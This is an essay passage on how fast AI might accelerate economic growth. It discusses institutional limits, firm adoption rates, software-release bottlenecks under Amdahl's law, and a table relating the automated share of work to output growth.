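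The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but finds a sustained 30% a year hard to imagine. It argues that present institutions couldn't support such growth, and that Erdil and Besiroglu are therefore in effect predicting widespread violations of property rights and a change of regime. It also rejects China's growth of 10 to 15% a year as a precedent, because China was catching up with richer countries. Institutions have changed radically before, so this argument doesn't rule out explosive growth. But it does mean that forecasting explosive growth partly requires forecasting politics, and growth models are little help with that.

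### Adoption and output in 2026

In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If this pace continues along the S-shaped curve common for new technologies, 90% of firms will use AI in about nine years. That is slow compared with the progress of AI models but fast compared with the spread of electricity. The share of firms using AI also doesn't measure how much of their work AI does, since it includes firms that use AI only to draft emails and are far from automated.

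Software is a better test of weak links, because programmers adopted AI early and need few permits. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%, according to an MIT Sloan article. Downloads did not rise to match.

If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, Amdahl's law implies that coding was originally about 36% of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then raise the number of releases by only 56%. This is a rough estimate, because the 180% increase in coding activity is the largest effect in the study, and more activity doesn't always mean faster coding. The downloads suggest another limit after release. People have limited time to find and try new programs, so more releases can compete for the same users.

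Both results fit the slow view, but they aren't strong evidence against the fast one, because the models on each side predict similar growth while most tasks still need people. The slower of Jones and Tonetti's two projections looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3% to people.

A simple calculation shows how late the acceleration could come. It assumes that AI takes over one percentage point of today's human work each year and has unlimited capacity to do that work. It also assumes that everyone AI replaces moves to the remaining tasks, and that σ is 0.5.

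| Share of today's human work already automated | Output growth over the next year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 56% |

The pace of automation is the same in every row, but growth speeds up because each newly automated task frees people to work on the shrinking number of tasks that remain. Real AI has limited capacity, so the actual figures would be lower. If people kept doing the last 5% of the work, automation could raise output at most 400-fold, and the acceleration would end there.

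Current data are more useful for estimating delays, because they show how long companies take to adopt AI for tasks it can already do. But those delays might shrink as AI improves, because companies now have to reorganise their work around tools that can do only part of a job. Besiroglu argues that AI able to do everything a person can would take over many tasks at once and need fewer changes to existing processes. It could fill a vacancy much as a new employee does. Delays in work that the law reserves for people, such as prescribing drugs, are more likely to persist, because a more capable AI would face the same rules until they changed.
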